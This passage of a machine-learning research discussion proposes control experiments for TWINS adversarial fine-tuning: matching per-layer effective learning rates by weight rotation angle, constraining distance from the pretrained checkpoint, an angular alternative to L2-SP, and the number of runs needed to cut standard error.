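To match the effective learning rates, a researcher could record the angle by which each layer's weights turn at every step under TWINS, then run plain adversarial training with a separate learning rate for each layer, adjusted to produce the same angles. Matching the nominal rate alone would not be enough, because TWINS adds two losses and its frozen branch changes the gradients. If plain training caught up, the pretrained statistics would matter mainly by changing the speed of learning. If it still had lower clean accuracy, the direction of the updates would have to explain the difference, and retention would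 be more plausible.

The distance penalty would test whether TWINS benefits from moving its weights farther from the checkpoint than plain adversarial training does. The penalty would hold TWINS to the same distance as plain training. If accuracy then fell, the extra movement was probably helping. If accuracy stayed the same or rose, the movement was unnecessary or harmful. Plain adversarial training would need the same penalty as a further comparison.

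L2-SP is a poor choice for this test because it changes the length of the weights as well as their direction. *Rethinking the Hyperparameters for Fine-tuning* (2020) found that ordinary weight decay usually worked best with a lower learning rate than L2-SP did, perhaps because weight decay shortens the weights, which already raises the effective learning rate. A penalty on the angle between the current and pretrained weights would avoid much of this problem in the layers before BN.

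With three runs per method, the average robust gain had a standard error of about 0.3 points. Reducing that error to 0.1 would take about 27 runs of each method on each dataset.
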